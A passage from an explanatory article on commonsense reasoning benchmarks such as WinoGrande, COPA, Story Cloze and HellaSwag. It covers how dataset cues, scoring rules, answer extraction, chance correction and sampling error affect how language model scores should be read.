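| GPT-2, 2019 | 70.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on 1,886 problems written by students | 72.2% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the same problems | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| People, in two studies | 92.1% and 96.5% |

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators, concluded that it met two of its three aims, being easy for people and gradable by anyone, but that it is not an adequate test of commonsense reasoning. They now think they were wrong to assume that a machine would need commonsense knowledge to resolve these pronouns because people seem to use it. The computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that clever engineers would solve the challenge by brute force without solving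 the problem of understanding.

They also found the coverage too narrow. Only one schema involves what one person knows about another's beliefs, and hardly any involve crafts or farming. The pronoun always refers to something named in the text, whereas in ordinary speech people say "I went to the hospital but they sent me home" without naming any staff. They doubt that any set of short examples of one simple task can test common sense adequately, and suggest longer tasks with free-form answers, though these are much harder to grade.

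Their criticism of the test applies regardless of which model is tested. But their low opinion of language models is based on systems up to the first ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

### Swapping the names

Even before the 90% result, researchers suspected that models were relying on quirks of the sentences. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* by swapping the names in a sentence. In one schema, Emma did not pass the ball to Janie although she saw that Janie was open, and the question is who saw this. Swapping the names changes the right answer from Emma to Janie, so a model that follows the sentence should change its answer too.

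Swapping the candidates leaves 131 of the sentences still making sense. The consistency score is the share of these on which the model's answer changes after the swap. Random guessing would score 50%. A combination of 14 language models scored 44.3%, so it kept the same name in more than half of the cases. Its accuracy fell from 63.4% on the original sentences to 53.4% on the swapped ones. The larger of the two GPT-2 models did better. Its consistency was about 63%, and its accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%.

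Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. The search-engine system didn't use the names, so swapping them changed its answer whenever it had found any evidence. Its expected consistency was about 90%, but its accuracy was only 58.8%.

Trichelair and colleagues also found that 13.5% of the sentences broke the rule against word association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get it "repaired" or "removed", depending on the version. People repair roofs and remove trees, so the rest of the sentence is hardly needed to work out what "it" means. The larger GPT-2 model answered 91.9% of such sentences correctly and 65.7% of the rest. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found that BERT, RoBERTa and other models of the time were similarly inconsistent, and tended to give the same answer after a small edit that should have reversed it. All these figures are for models from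 2019 or earlier, but swapping names takes almost no effort and works just as well on a new model.

### WinoGrande and AfLite

Sakaguchi and colleagues wanted far more schemas than experts could write, so they paid crowd workers to write them in pairs. To vary the topics, each worker had to use a word from a randomly chosen WikiHow article. The two sentences in a pair had to be 15 to 30 words long and share at least 70% of their words. Each sentence has a blank in place of the pronoun. Three other workers then checked each of the 77,000 questions. The team kept a question if most of the three got it right, found one option clearly better, and could not answer it from the words next to the blank alone. About 53,000 questions passed.

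People can spot an obvious association in a single sentence, but not a pattern that runs through thousands. The team therefore developed AfLite, a program that removes items with such patterns. Adversarial filtering, as in SWAG, replaces easy distractors with harder ones, whereas AfLite discards the whole item. It works as follows:

1. The team fine-tunes RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and sets those questions aside for good.
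2. RoBERTa converts each of the remaining 47,000 questions into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
3. The program picks 10,000 questions at random and trains a linear classifier on them. This is a very simple model that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. It then predicts the answers to all the other questions. The program does this 64 times with different random selections.
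4. For each question, it calculates the share of correct predictions by classifiers that had not trained on it.
5. It removes the 500 questions with the highest shares, as long as each share is at least 75%, and starts again from step 3. It stops when fewer than 500 questions reach 75%, or when fewer than 10,000 are left.

If 50 of the classifiers did not train on a particular question and 45 of them answer it correctly, its share is 90% and it is likely to be removed. In one removed pair, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored blocks because he found them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A model that has learned to match the pleasant word with the liked object and the unpleasant word with the ignored one can answer both without knowing anything about monkeys or toys.

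AfLite left 12,282 questions, which the team split into 9,248 for training, 1,267 for validation and 1,767 for testing. The often-quoted total of about 44,000 (43,972) includes the questions that AfLite removed, which the team released as extra training material.

On the test set, people scored 94.0% by majority vote of three, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and BERT scored 64.9%. RoBERTa's score depended heavily on the questions that AfLite removed. When it trained only on the 9,248 filtered questions, it did no better than chance, but with 10,234 questions from the full training set it reached 74.7%. The removed questions evidently contain something that helps with the filtered ones too, but we can't tell from the scores whether it is real knowledge or a pattern that AfLite missed. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 had reached 87.5% by 2023 with a few worked examples. It also notes that many researchers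 report validation scores because the test answers are not public.

The original design paired sentences so that a clue that ignores the changed word would give the wrong answer for one of the two. The filter weakened this safeguard because it often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, leaving about a third of the filtered questions without a partner. Kocijan and colleagues are more critical, and say that WinoGrande's schemas are often flawed and fall well short of Levesque's rules.

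### What the items leave out

Each Social IQa item gives the model a finished description, one question and three options, so it doesn't test whether the model can adjust to people's reactions or recover from saying the wrong thing. After Alex spills the food, for example, the family might laugh or start an argument, and a person in that kitchen would watch their faces to decide what to do next.

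PIQA does not test sight or touch. The text already identifies the hair net and says where to put it. Someone at home would have to find one, judge whether the mesh was fine enough and keep it from being sucked into the hose. WinoGrande narrows the task further by naming two people or objects, so the model only has to choose between them and doesn't have to work out which ones are relevant.

All three benchmarks are in English and reflect their writers' assumptions. Kocijan and colleagues give an example from the original schemas, in which Bob paid for Charlie's college education and Charlie acts as though it never happened. Readers are supposed to find Charlie ungrateful, but the example may not work as well where college is nearly free. Global PIQA partly fills this gap, although it describes its items as snapshots by particular authors, not portraits of whole cultures, and so far includes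 no indigenous languages of the Americas. Its 100 Lingala items are still a better starting point than 44,000 English ones for a developer whose users speak Lingala.

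## Scoring a model and reading the number

A benchmark's items and answer key are fixed, but testers can use different rules to decide which option a model has chosen. Two testers can run the same model on the same HellaSwag items and report scores more than 20 points apart without either making a mistake. To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the scoring rule, the chance level and the number of items.

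### Scoring the text of each option

Here is an invented item in COPA's style. The premise is "The child started crying", and the question asks for the cause. Option A is "she had dropped her ice cream" and option B is "she was at school". The tester writes "The child started crying because" and has the model compute the log-likelihood of each option as a continuation. There are three common ways to turn the results into a choice. With c for the context, a for an option and d for a short neutral text:

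total(a) = log P(a | c)

mean(a) = log P(a | c) / length of a

relative(a) = log P(a | c) − log P(a | d)

Under each rule, the option with the highest score is the model's answer. With these invented numbers, the rules disagree:

| | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 6 | 4 | |
| Total log-likelihood after the premise | −12 | −10 | B |
| Mean per token | −2.0 | −2.5 | A |
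| Mean per character (30 and 18, with the leading space) | −0.40 | −0.56 | A |
| Log-likelihood after "because" alone | −19 | −13 | |
| Relative score | 7 | 3 | A |

The total is the simplest rule, and it corresponds to the probability that the model would write exactly that option. But it is biased towards short options, which helps B here.

Dividing by length removes much of this bias without extra computation. But it can favour a long option that ends in a stock phrase, because the last words are easy to predict and raise the mean. Testers also disagree about the unit of length. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a note from the research group behind the widely used Language Model Evaluation Harness, argues against counting tokens because two models could give every text the same probability and still get different scores if they split the text into tokens differently. The harness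 therefore divides by bytes, which are the same as characters in ordinary English text. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, considers this argument irrelevant because the rule only has to rank the options within one model.

The relative score measures how much the premise raises an option's probability. In the example, the premise multiplies A's probability by about 1,100 (e⁷) and B's by about 20 (e³). This is pointwise mutual information again, but with probabilities from a language model instead of word counts. It requires an extra calculation for each option, and the result depends on the neutral text. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found that estimates with no preceding text varied wildly, so they used the end of the prompt as the neutral text, such as "because" for COPA and "? the answer is:"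 for CommonsenseQA.

The relative score had an early success on Story Cloze. In *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017) trained a small neural network on ROCStories. It scored 55% when it chose the ending with the higher probability given the story. When they divided that probability by the ending's probability without the story, the score rose to 67.7%, so the first rule had understated what the network had learned about the stories.

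### Surface form competition

Besides length, competition from other wordings can give a good option a low probability. One CommonsenseQA item asks what someone who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options include "whirlpool bath", "coffee cup", "cup" and "puddle". Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a model that isn't shown the options spreads its probability over everything it might write, including "bathtub" and "a bathtub", which are much more common phrases. This leaves little probability for "whirlpool bath", which may score lower than "puddle".

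Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. Different wordings of the same idea share a limited amount of probability, and only one of them is among the answer options. In one of their COPA examples, a bar closed because "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gave this option a log-likelihood of about −16. Changing the time to 3:30 lowered it to about −20, making the option roughly 55 times less likely even though the new time explains the closing just as well.

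They tested the idea by reversing COPA items, scoring the premise after each cause rather than each cause after the premise. For example, they scored "the bar closed" after "it was 3 AM so". The model then scores the same words both times, so different wordings don't compete. The log-likelihood was about −12 for either time of night, and the total, mean and relative score necessarily agreed on every item.

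Holtzman and colleagues concluded that competition was the main reason the other two rules scored lower. Their figures support this only weakly. If competition lowered the total's accuracy, reversing the items should have raised it. Across eight sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3, the total's accuracy was higher on the reversed items for four models, the same for one and lower for three. For the largest model, it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have cancelled out some of the benefit.

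*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) explains that competition from synonyms cannot change the result if the total probability of all text outside the list of options is smaller than the gap between the two leading options. If the leading options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, at most 0.2 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of the second option, it would reach only 0.4. If the leading options have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25, the unlisted text could easily have decided the outcome.

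### Asking for the letter

Alternatively, the tester can show the model all the options, labeled with letters, and have it answer "A" or "B". The tester then either compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token or lets the model write a reply and finds the letter in it. The length of an option and its synonyms no longer affect the score. The model can also compare the options with each other, which it has to do if one of them is "none of the above". Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that many commercial models can only be scored on written replies, because their providers do not release the probabilities.

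Scoring letters works only if a model can handle the multiple-choice format. Some weak models tend to pick the same letter whatever answer it stands for. Gu and colleagues compared the two formats on 15 models released without training to follow instructions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the eight weakest models scored barely above chance with letters but clearly above chance with the text of each answer. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, however, scored 93.7% with letters and only 69.0% with answer texts.

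On Social IQa, CommonsenseQA and PIQA, the stronger models also did better when they answered with letters. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, answering with letters at best matched the other format. This makes sense because both benchmarks consist of text with a piece missing, and these models learned to continue text.

### Which rule for which dataset

For every multiple-choice dataset, the evaluation harness reports accuracy based on the total score as "acc" and accuracy based on the mean per byte as "acc_norm". Biderman and colleagues also list the relative score as an option, named "acc_mutual_info". So an accuracy "from the harness" is ambiguous unless the writer names the measure. *OLMES* fixes one rule per dataset for scoring answer texts. The table lists these rules with the accuracy that Holtzman and colleagues measured for the largest GPT-3 without worked examples.

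| Dataset | GPT-3, total | GPT-3, mean per token | GPT-3, relative | Rule in *OLMES* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% | |
| Story Cloze | 79.3% | 83.1% | 84.0% | |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% | Mean per character |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% | Relative |
| PIQA | | | | Mean per character |
| Social IQa | | | | Mean per character |
| WinoGrande | | | | Total |

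On HellaSwag, the choice of rule changes GPT-3's score by almost 24 points. Holtzman and colleagues explain that HellaSwag's distractors stay on topic but read strangely, so an ending that sounds natural is more likely to be right. The relative score removes that evidence. Gu and colleagues found that the mean per character was the best rule on HellaSwag for all 15 models they tested. On CommonsenseQA, where answers are short and sometimes unusual, such as "whirlpool bath", the relative score was best for eight of the 15.

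The rule makes no difference in WinoGrande because the scored words are identical for both options, as in the reversed COPA items. The tester puts each name in the blank and scores the rest of the sentence, for example "had less time to get ready for school" after "Robert" and after "Samuel".

GPT-3's developers used the mean per token for most datasets and the relative score for three, and EleutherAI notes that they gave no reason except that it worked better. Gu and colleagues also chose the rules for *OLMES* partly by results, but they chose them once for all models. This lowers an individual model's score only slightly. On CommonsenseQA, the fixed rule scored an average of 0.6 points below each model's best rule. *OLMES* still lets each model use whichever format suits it better, letters or answer texts, so a table of its scores can mix the two.

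### How far a score moves for other reasons

A single space can change a score considerably. Prompts often end in "Answer:", and the tester then reads off the probability of each letter. In ordinary text a space follows the colon, and most models treat the space and the letter as one token. If the tester types the space at the end of the prompt, the model has to continue with a bare letter, which is a different token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two placements of the space on 15 open models. In its tests, Qwen 2.5 72B, an Alibaba model, scored 76.7% on HellaSwag with the space in the prompt and 11.7 points more with the space attached to the letter. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with 57 subjects, the same change moved Qwen ahead of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct into first place. Attaching the space to the letter helped nearly everywhere, so it is the better choice.

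The format can matter even more. Biderman and colleagues ran several models from 2022 to 2024 on ARC-Challenge. Mistral 7B rose from 50.1% with answer texts to 72.4% with letters, whereas Falcon 7B fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. The gap between the two models was therefore 9.9 points with answer texts and 46.5 with letters. Testers don't always report which format they used. Gu and colleagues found two published scores for Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge, 60.2% and 78.6%, both reported as using 25 worked examples.

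Small changes in wording matter less if the format stays the same. When Gu and colleagues changed the punctuation, the word before the answer and three of the five worked examples, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on PIQA stayed between 80.7% and 82.8%, which is within the uncertainty for 1,000 items. Their alternative prompts were all natural, though, and odd prompts might have lowered accuracy more.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the software has to find the answer in the text. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, had four people read 1,000 replies from eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and note which answer each model intended. They then compared three automatic methods with the human readings, using kappa:

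| Method | No format instruction | Reasoning first | Instructed to write "Answer:" and a letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable letter as first token | 0.75 | | 0.94 |
| Search for set phrases | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| Language model trained to extract answers | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

These errors affect the scores. When models reasoned before answering, the search for set phrases found no answer in 8.2% of replies to a corrected version of MMLU and gave an average accuracy of 57.6%. The extraction model gave 60.3% for the same replies, but it tends to supply an answer even when the reply doesn't contain a clear one. When Molfese and colleagues gave it 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option and whose last line named another, it marked only 1.9% as having no valid answer.

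The simple remedy is to tell the model exactly how to answer, but this lowers scores slightly. The eight models Molfese and colleagues tested averaged 58.0% with a fixed format and 60.3% with free reasoning. Those tests used science and general-knowledge questions, and the gap may be smaller for everyday questions that need no working out.

Scoring is also harder when a model produces a long chain of thought before its reply. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) gives an example in which a search rule takes an answer from the middle of the chain of thought and misses the formal answer at the end. A tester can catch most such errors by comparing a few dozen replies with the extracted answers.

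Comparing only the permitted answers causes a less visible problem, because this method always yields a result, even if the model was about to write something else. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. In 118 of 120 cases, the model's most probable next token was a letter from A to D, which answered the quoted question instead. The five numbers typically had a combined probability of about one in a quadrillion, but the software still rescaled their probabilities into a forecast.

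Such forecasts were, on average across three Qwen models, no better than chance at predicting which questions the reader would get right. When Guo and colleagues began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the models put most of the probability on numbers, and the forecasts became somewhat informative. Their task is unlike a commonsense benchmark, but their check works for any list of options. Testers can record the total probability of the permitted answers and look more closely if it is typically below one half.

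### Correcting for guessing

Once the scoring is sound, the chance level is the next thing to take into account. The share of items that a model answers without guessing is roughly:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

An accuracy of 80% gives a chance-corrected score of (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60 with two options and (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 0.75 with five. A model at chance level gets 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

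The correction can reverse which of two scores looks better. In Gu and colleagues' results, Pythia 1B, a very small model, scored 52.7% on WinoGrande and 50.9% on CommonsenseQA. The corrected scores are 0.05 on WinoGrande and 0.39 on CommonsenseQA. The model had learned a fair amount about how concepts are related, but almost nothing that helped with WinoGrande.

The formula gives too high a score to a model that can rule out some of the options. If the model eliminates three wrong options out of five and then guesses, it will be right half the time and still get credit for some of its guesses. Corrected scores put benchmarks with different numbers of options on a common scale, but they don't make the items equally hard.

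### Sampling error

The items of a benchmark are a sample of all the questions its makers could have written, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For an accuracy p on n items, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is 5.9 percentage points on 100 items, 2.6 on COPA's 500 test items and 0.6 on HellaSwag's 10,042 validation items. Many testers run only part of a large dataset to save time. *OLMES*, for example, uses 1,000 HellaSwag items, which raises the margin to 1.9 points. Correcting for guessing also widens the margin. A COPA accuracy of 90% ± 2.6 points becomes a corrected score of 0.80 ± 0.05.

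Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same items, because items that both get right or both get wrong don't help show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one model gets right. If the first model alone is right on b items and the second alone on c items, the test statistic is (b − c)² / (b + c), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

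Suppose one model gets 460 COPA items right and another gets 450. If only the first is right on 20 items and only the second on 10, McNemar's statistic is (20 − 10)² / (20 + 10) = 3.3, and the difference could be luck. If those counts are 12 and 2, the statistic is 100 / 14 = 7.1, and the difference probably isn't luck. The accuracies differ by two points in both cases, so they can't distinguish one case from the other. This is a good reason to save a model's answer to every item.

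These calculations cover only the uncertainty from the choice of items. The prompt, the scoring rule and errors in the answer key can each have a larger effect. On HellaSwag, the margin is 0.6 points, but a misplaced space can lower the score by 11.

### Where scores stand

Gu and colleagues' 2024 scores for five of the datasets are consistent because one team ran them all in the same way. The table also includes the human scores reported by the datasets' creators. The figures in brackets are corrected for guessing.

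| Dataset | Pythia 1B | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 50.9% (0.39) | 73.9% (0.67) | 83.2% (0.79) | 88.9% (0.86) |
| HellaSwag | 48.0% (0.31) | 81.8% (0.76) | 89.5% (0.86) | 95.6% (0.94) |
| PIQA | 68.9% (0.38) | 81.6% (0.63) | 91.6% (0.83) | 94.9% (0.90) |
| Social IQa | 46.4% (0.20) | 70.2% (0.55) | 78.9% (0.68) | 84.4% (0.77) |
| WinoGrande | 52.7% (0.05) | 76.2% (0.52) | 84.1% (0.68) | 94.0% (0.88) |

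An open model from 2024, given five worked examples and no fine-tuning, came within about six points of the human score on every dataset except WinoGrande. Far stronger models have appeared since, so these gaps don't reflect what current models can do. COPA scores were already near the maximum by 2024, and the best models of 2026 make no mistakes on the English items in the parallel part of Global PIQA.

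A model that reasons well will score below 100% on the older datasets because some of the answers in their keys are wrong. Human scores are a rough guide to the highest score that good reasoning can reach. A model that scores 90% on Social IQa, which is above the human score, may have learned the habits of the question writers and not just more about people.

A high score on a single benchmark is worth checking against others. In the same tests, OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 85.8% on CommonsenseQA, beating Llama 3 70B, which is ten times larger. But it was about ten points behind on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Its training text may have contained many questions like those in CommonsenseQA, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

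Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are near the highest level anyone has observed. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks. These levels were somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old (54.5%) than among those under two years old (42.9%), but chance could explain the difference. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated. Keeping the test answers private made no visible difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks did so.

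Their measure is stricter than the ordinary margin of error. To prevent very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they replace the number of items with its square root, so a benchmark with 10,000 items counts as if it had 100. At 90% accuracy, this increases the margin from 0.6 points to 5.9. Two models may therefore still differ by the usual test on a large benchmark that this measure classes as saturated.

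Developers may leave a dataset out of a report because it is saturated or for other reasons. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports from major developers between 2022 and 2025, and Biderman and colleagues describe the commercial pressure to choose those that make a model look good. A missing HellaSwag score is therefore not evidence of either a perfect result or a poor one.

### Small models and early training

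The older datasets are still useful for testing weak models. Pythia 1B and Llama 3 8B are 13 to 34 points apart on the five datasets in the table, far more than the margin of error. Developers of small models can use such differences to compare designs or sets of training text. Gu and colleagues note that tests of mathematics, programming or free writing are less informative at this stage, because small models that have not yet learned to follow instructions fail most of them.

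The same is true of a large model early in its training. Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424 on MMLU throughout its training. When scored on answer letters, the model stayed at chance level until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens. Scoring the answer texts showed progress well before that, but those scores levelled off later, when the letters became the better measure. A team that tested only with letters might have abandoned a good set of training text before any progress showed.

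Some datasets are better than others for testing whether a change to a small model has helped. Pythia 1B scores 52.7% on WinoGrande, which is barely distinguishable from guessing, so an improvement would be hard to detect there. HellaSwag and PIQA show clear differences from the smallest models upward, and HellaSwag also has 10,042 items, enough to detect an improvement of a point or two.

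## Checking whether the answer can be found without the question

A commonsense score is supposed to show that a model connected each context with the right option. If the model can pick the right option without the context, the score may show something else. In a context-removed test, the tester runs the model on the options alone to see whether it still beats guessing. BERT scored 60.4% on SWAG in a test of this kind, which also scrambled the words of the endings.

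### How to run the test

1. Run the model on the complete items and save its answer to each one.
2. Delete the context and run the model again, with the same options in the same order and under the same scoring rule. In the COPA item about the broken toe, the model now sees only that a man got a hole in his sock or dropped a hammer on his foot.
3. Compare the new accuracy with the chance level, allowing for the margin of error. If the right answer is in one position more often than in the others, compare with the score for always choosing that position.
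4. Count the items on which the model gave the same answer both times.

The relative score is no use here, because without a context its two log-likelihoods are identical and every option scores zero.

The count in step 4 is easy to misread, because two sets of answers overlap even when they have nothing to do with each other. If a model's accuracy is a with the context and b without it, and the items have n options, unrelated answers would agree on about this share of items:

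expected agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (n − 1)

The first term covers items the model gets right both times, and the second covers items where it gives the same wrong answer both times, assuming errors spread evenly over the distractors. With four options, a = 0.9 and b = 0.6, the expected agreement is 0.54 + 0.013, or about 55%. Only agreement well above that figure suggests the context made little difference to the model's choices.

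Some researchers fine-tune a model on the options alone, and others prompt a model without the context. Fine-tuning is better for finding out how much a benchmark's options reveal about the answer, because the model can learn any regularity in the training items. Prompting shows only the cues that a particular model already responds to, and those are the cues that matter when judging that model's zero-shot score.

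### Writing style in Story Cloze

*A Corpus and Evaluation Framework for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories* (2016) introduced Story Cloze and said it was "safe to say" that any model that did well on the test had some deeper understanding of stories. A year later, Schwartz and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the endings of the validation items, without the stories. Given one ending at a time, it predicted whether a worker had written it as a right or a wrong ending, and it was correct for 64.5% of them. Exactly one ending of each pair in the test is right, so when the classifier gave both the same label, the team reversed the less certain one. This raised accuracy to 72.4%, compared with 74.7% for the best published system at the time.

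The classifier used only the length of an ending, short sequences of words and parts of speech, and sequences of four characters. The same worker wrote both endings of a pair, so the classifier could not have worked by telling writers apart. The difference it detected came from the task, because people write differently when asked for an ending that doesn't fit.

| More common in right endings | More common in wrong endings |
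|---|---|
| Pronouns | A name at the start |
| "And" | A common noun at the end |
| Adjectives | Verbs ending in "-ing" |
| "To" followed by a verb | Negative words such as "hates" |

In one story, John admits he has been acting silly to make a girl at work like him. The right ending, in which the girl finds this charming and gives him a second chance, contains the word "and". The wrong ending, "John was happy about being rejected", starts with a name and contains an "-ing" verb. Schwartz and colleagues note that earlier research found similar differences between lies and truthful writing, such as fewer pronouns and more negative words in lies. They suspect that writing a deliberately wrong ending puts people in a different state of mind, but they did not test this.

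Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, tried to repair the benchmark. They found more cues, including "not" and "pizza", which was common in wrong endings. Perhaps workers replacing an object with a wrong one chose the first common thing they thought of. The team's own classifier, which saw only the endings, scored 71.5% on the original test.

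They then collected 5,000 new stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings. In one, workers again wrote both endings, but had to keep them similar in tone and within two words of each other in length. In the other, workers edited a story's real fifth sentence until the story no longer made sense. They could change its length by at most three words and could not simply add "not". Editing worked slightly better, lowering the endings-only classifier's accuracy to 69.5%, compared with 70.9% for the other method. After three raters checked each item, the team released Story Cloze 1.5, with 1,571 validation items and 1,571 test items.

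On the new test set, the endings-only classifier scored 64.4%. The system that had scored best on the original test used the stories as well as the endings, but it fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below the endings-only classifier. Much of its earlier success must therefore have come from the endings.

Sharma and colleagues admit that 64.4% is still high, and a stronger model scores higher from the same endings. In *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, Cui, Che and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a model based on BERT and tested it with the whole story, parts of it and none of it.

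| What the model received | Original Story Cloze | Story Cloze 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole story and endings | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| Story without its fourth sentence | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| Sentences in random order | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Endings only | 80.6% | 69.1% |

After correction for guessing, the endings-only score is about three quarters of the full-story score on the original Story Cloze test and about three fifths on Story Cloze 1.5, so the revision only partly fixed the problem.

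Deleting one sentence at a time extends the context-removed test by showing which part of the context a model needs. Removing any one of the first three sentences changed accuracy by no more than half a point, while removing the fourth lowered it by 6.5 to 7 points. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, a wrestling match ends in a tie, and the wrong ending says that Janet won the first-place trophy. The word "tie" is enough to reject that ending. So this model used the stories, but for most items it needed little beyond the last sentence, as Srinivasan and colleagues had found with an earlier network.

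### Word cues in COPA

When Schwartz and colleagues applied their Story Cloze classifier to COPA, it scored 53.2%, close to chance. They attribute this partly to COPA's instructions, which told writers to be brief and to avoid names and slang. But COPA's options could still contain other kinds of cues.

Kavumba, Inoue and colleagues (2019), in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, tested whether a model could choose the right answer from the options alone. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do simple mental tasks but was responding to its handler's unintended cues.) They trained RoBERTa on the options of COPA's 500 development items, without the premises. Its accuracy on the test items averaged 59.6% over three runs, above chance by more than the margin of error.

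To find out what gave the answers away, they examined single words, using three measures from earlier research on arguments:

applicability = number of items in which the word occurs in one option but not the other

productivity = share of those items in which the option with the word is correct

coverage = applicability / total number of items

The word "a" occurs in only one of the two options in 106 of the 500 development items, so its applicability is 106 and its coverage is 106 / 500 = 21.2%. It is in the correct option in 61 of those 106 items, so its productivity is 61 / 106 = 57.5%.

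We can also use these numbers to calculate how much a cue raises accuracy. Suppose a program picks the option with "a" whenever only one option has it, and guesses otherwise. Its expected accuracy is 0.5 + coverage × (productivity − 0.5), which is 0.5 + 0.212 × 0.075, or 51.6%. If a word's productivity is below 50%, the program should pick the option without it.

| Word | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy from this word alone |
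|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 57.5% | 21.2% | 51.6% |
| the | 85 | 38.8% | 17.0% | 51.9% |
| to | 82 | 40.2% | 16.4% | 51.6% |
| was | 55 | 61.8% | 11.0% | 51.3% |
| in | 47 | 55.3% | 9.4% | 50.5% |

No single word would get RoBERTa near 59.6% accuracy, so it must have combined many weak cues or found something other than single words. The imbalance for "a" could be due to chance, since 106 coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 61 to 45 about one time in seven. The result on the separate test items is much better evidence that COPA's options contain clues to the correct answer.

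To study whether a model still relies on such cues when it has the premise, Kavumba and colleagues divided the test set into 190 "easy" items, which RoBERTa had solved without the premise in all three runs, and 310 "hard" ones. BERT, fine-tuned on complete COPA items, scored 83.9% on the easy items and 71.9% on the hard ones.

Most of BERT's 12-point gap between the easy and hard items is probably due to cues it learned from the training items, rather than to the easy items being easier in general. The PMI system from 2011, which counted words in blog stories and had no chance to learn COPA's cues, scored 65.8% on the easy items and 65.2% on the hard ones. But a later PMI system showed a gap of about six points.

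### Balanced COPA

Balanced COPA makes these cues useless. For each of the 500 development items, people wrote a new premise that makes the other option correct. In one original item, the premise is that a stain came out of a shirt, and the possible causes are "I bleached the shirt" and "I patched the shirt". The mirrored item has the same options, but its premise is that the shirt no longer has a hole, so patching is correct.

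Every option is now right once and wrong once, so the productivity of every word is 50%. A model that ignores the premise chooses the same option in both items and gets one right.

| Model and training items | Easy test items | Hard test items | All test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original COPA | 83.9% | 71.9% | 76.5% |
| BERT, Balanced COPA | 74.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% |
| RoBERTa, original COPA | 91.6% | 85.3% | 87.7% |
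| RoBERTa, Balanced COPA | 88.9% | 89.0% | 89.0% |

After training on Balanced COPA, BERT did about equally well on the easy and the hard items. Its overall accuracy fell by only two points, less than the usual variation between runs. BERT had used the cues when they helped, but it had also learned something else, because it still answered nearly three quarters of the items correctly once training gave it no reason to use them.

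Part of the improvement on hard items may come from having 1,000 training items instead of 500. Trained on only half of the balanced items, BERT scored 76.8% on the easy items and 72.8% on the hard ones. That 4-point gap was still a third of what it had been.

The mirrored items are a little harder for people, whose majority vote was correct on 97% of a sample of them, compared with 100% of original items. In one mirrored item, somebody receives a package addressed to someone else and takes it to the post office. The original premise is almost the same, except that the package is their own and makes them curious, so the difference is easy to miss.

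Only the development items have mirrored versions, and the official test set still contains its cues. To test a model without fine-tuning, it is therefore better to use the 1,000 balanced items and count the pairs in which both answers are right. Random guessing gets both right in a quarter of the pairs.

Balanced COPA does not stop a model from using associations between the premise and an option. "Bleached" goes with "stain" just as "patched" goes with "hole", and a program that counts how often words appear together could use both associations.

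### The HellaSwag audit

In HellaSwag, people wrote the right endings and a 2018 language model wrote the wrong ones, so the two probably differ in style. Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) ran the context-removed test on all 10,042 validation items in *What the HellaSwag?*, using eight models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and two with 32 billion. They deleted the description of the situation and kept only the opening words of the sentence that the options complete, such as "He". The table gives the results for four of the models, two of them scored in two ways. The last column applies the formula for expected agreement to the accuracies.

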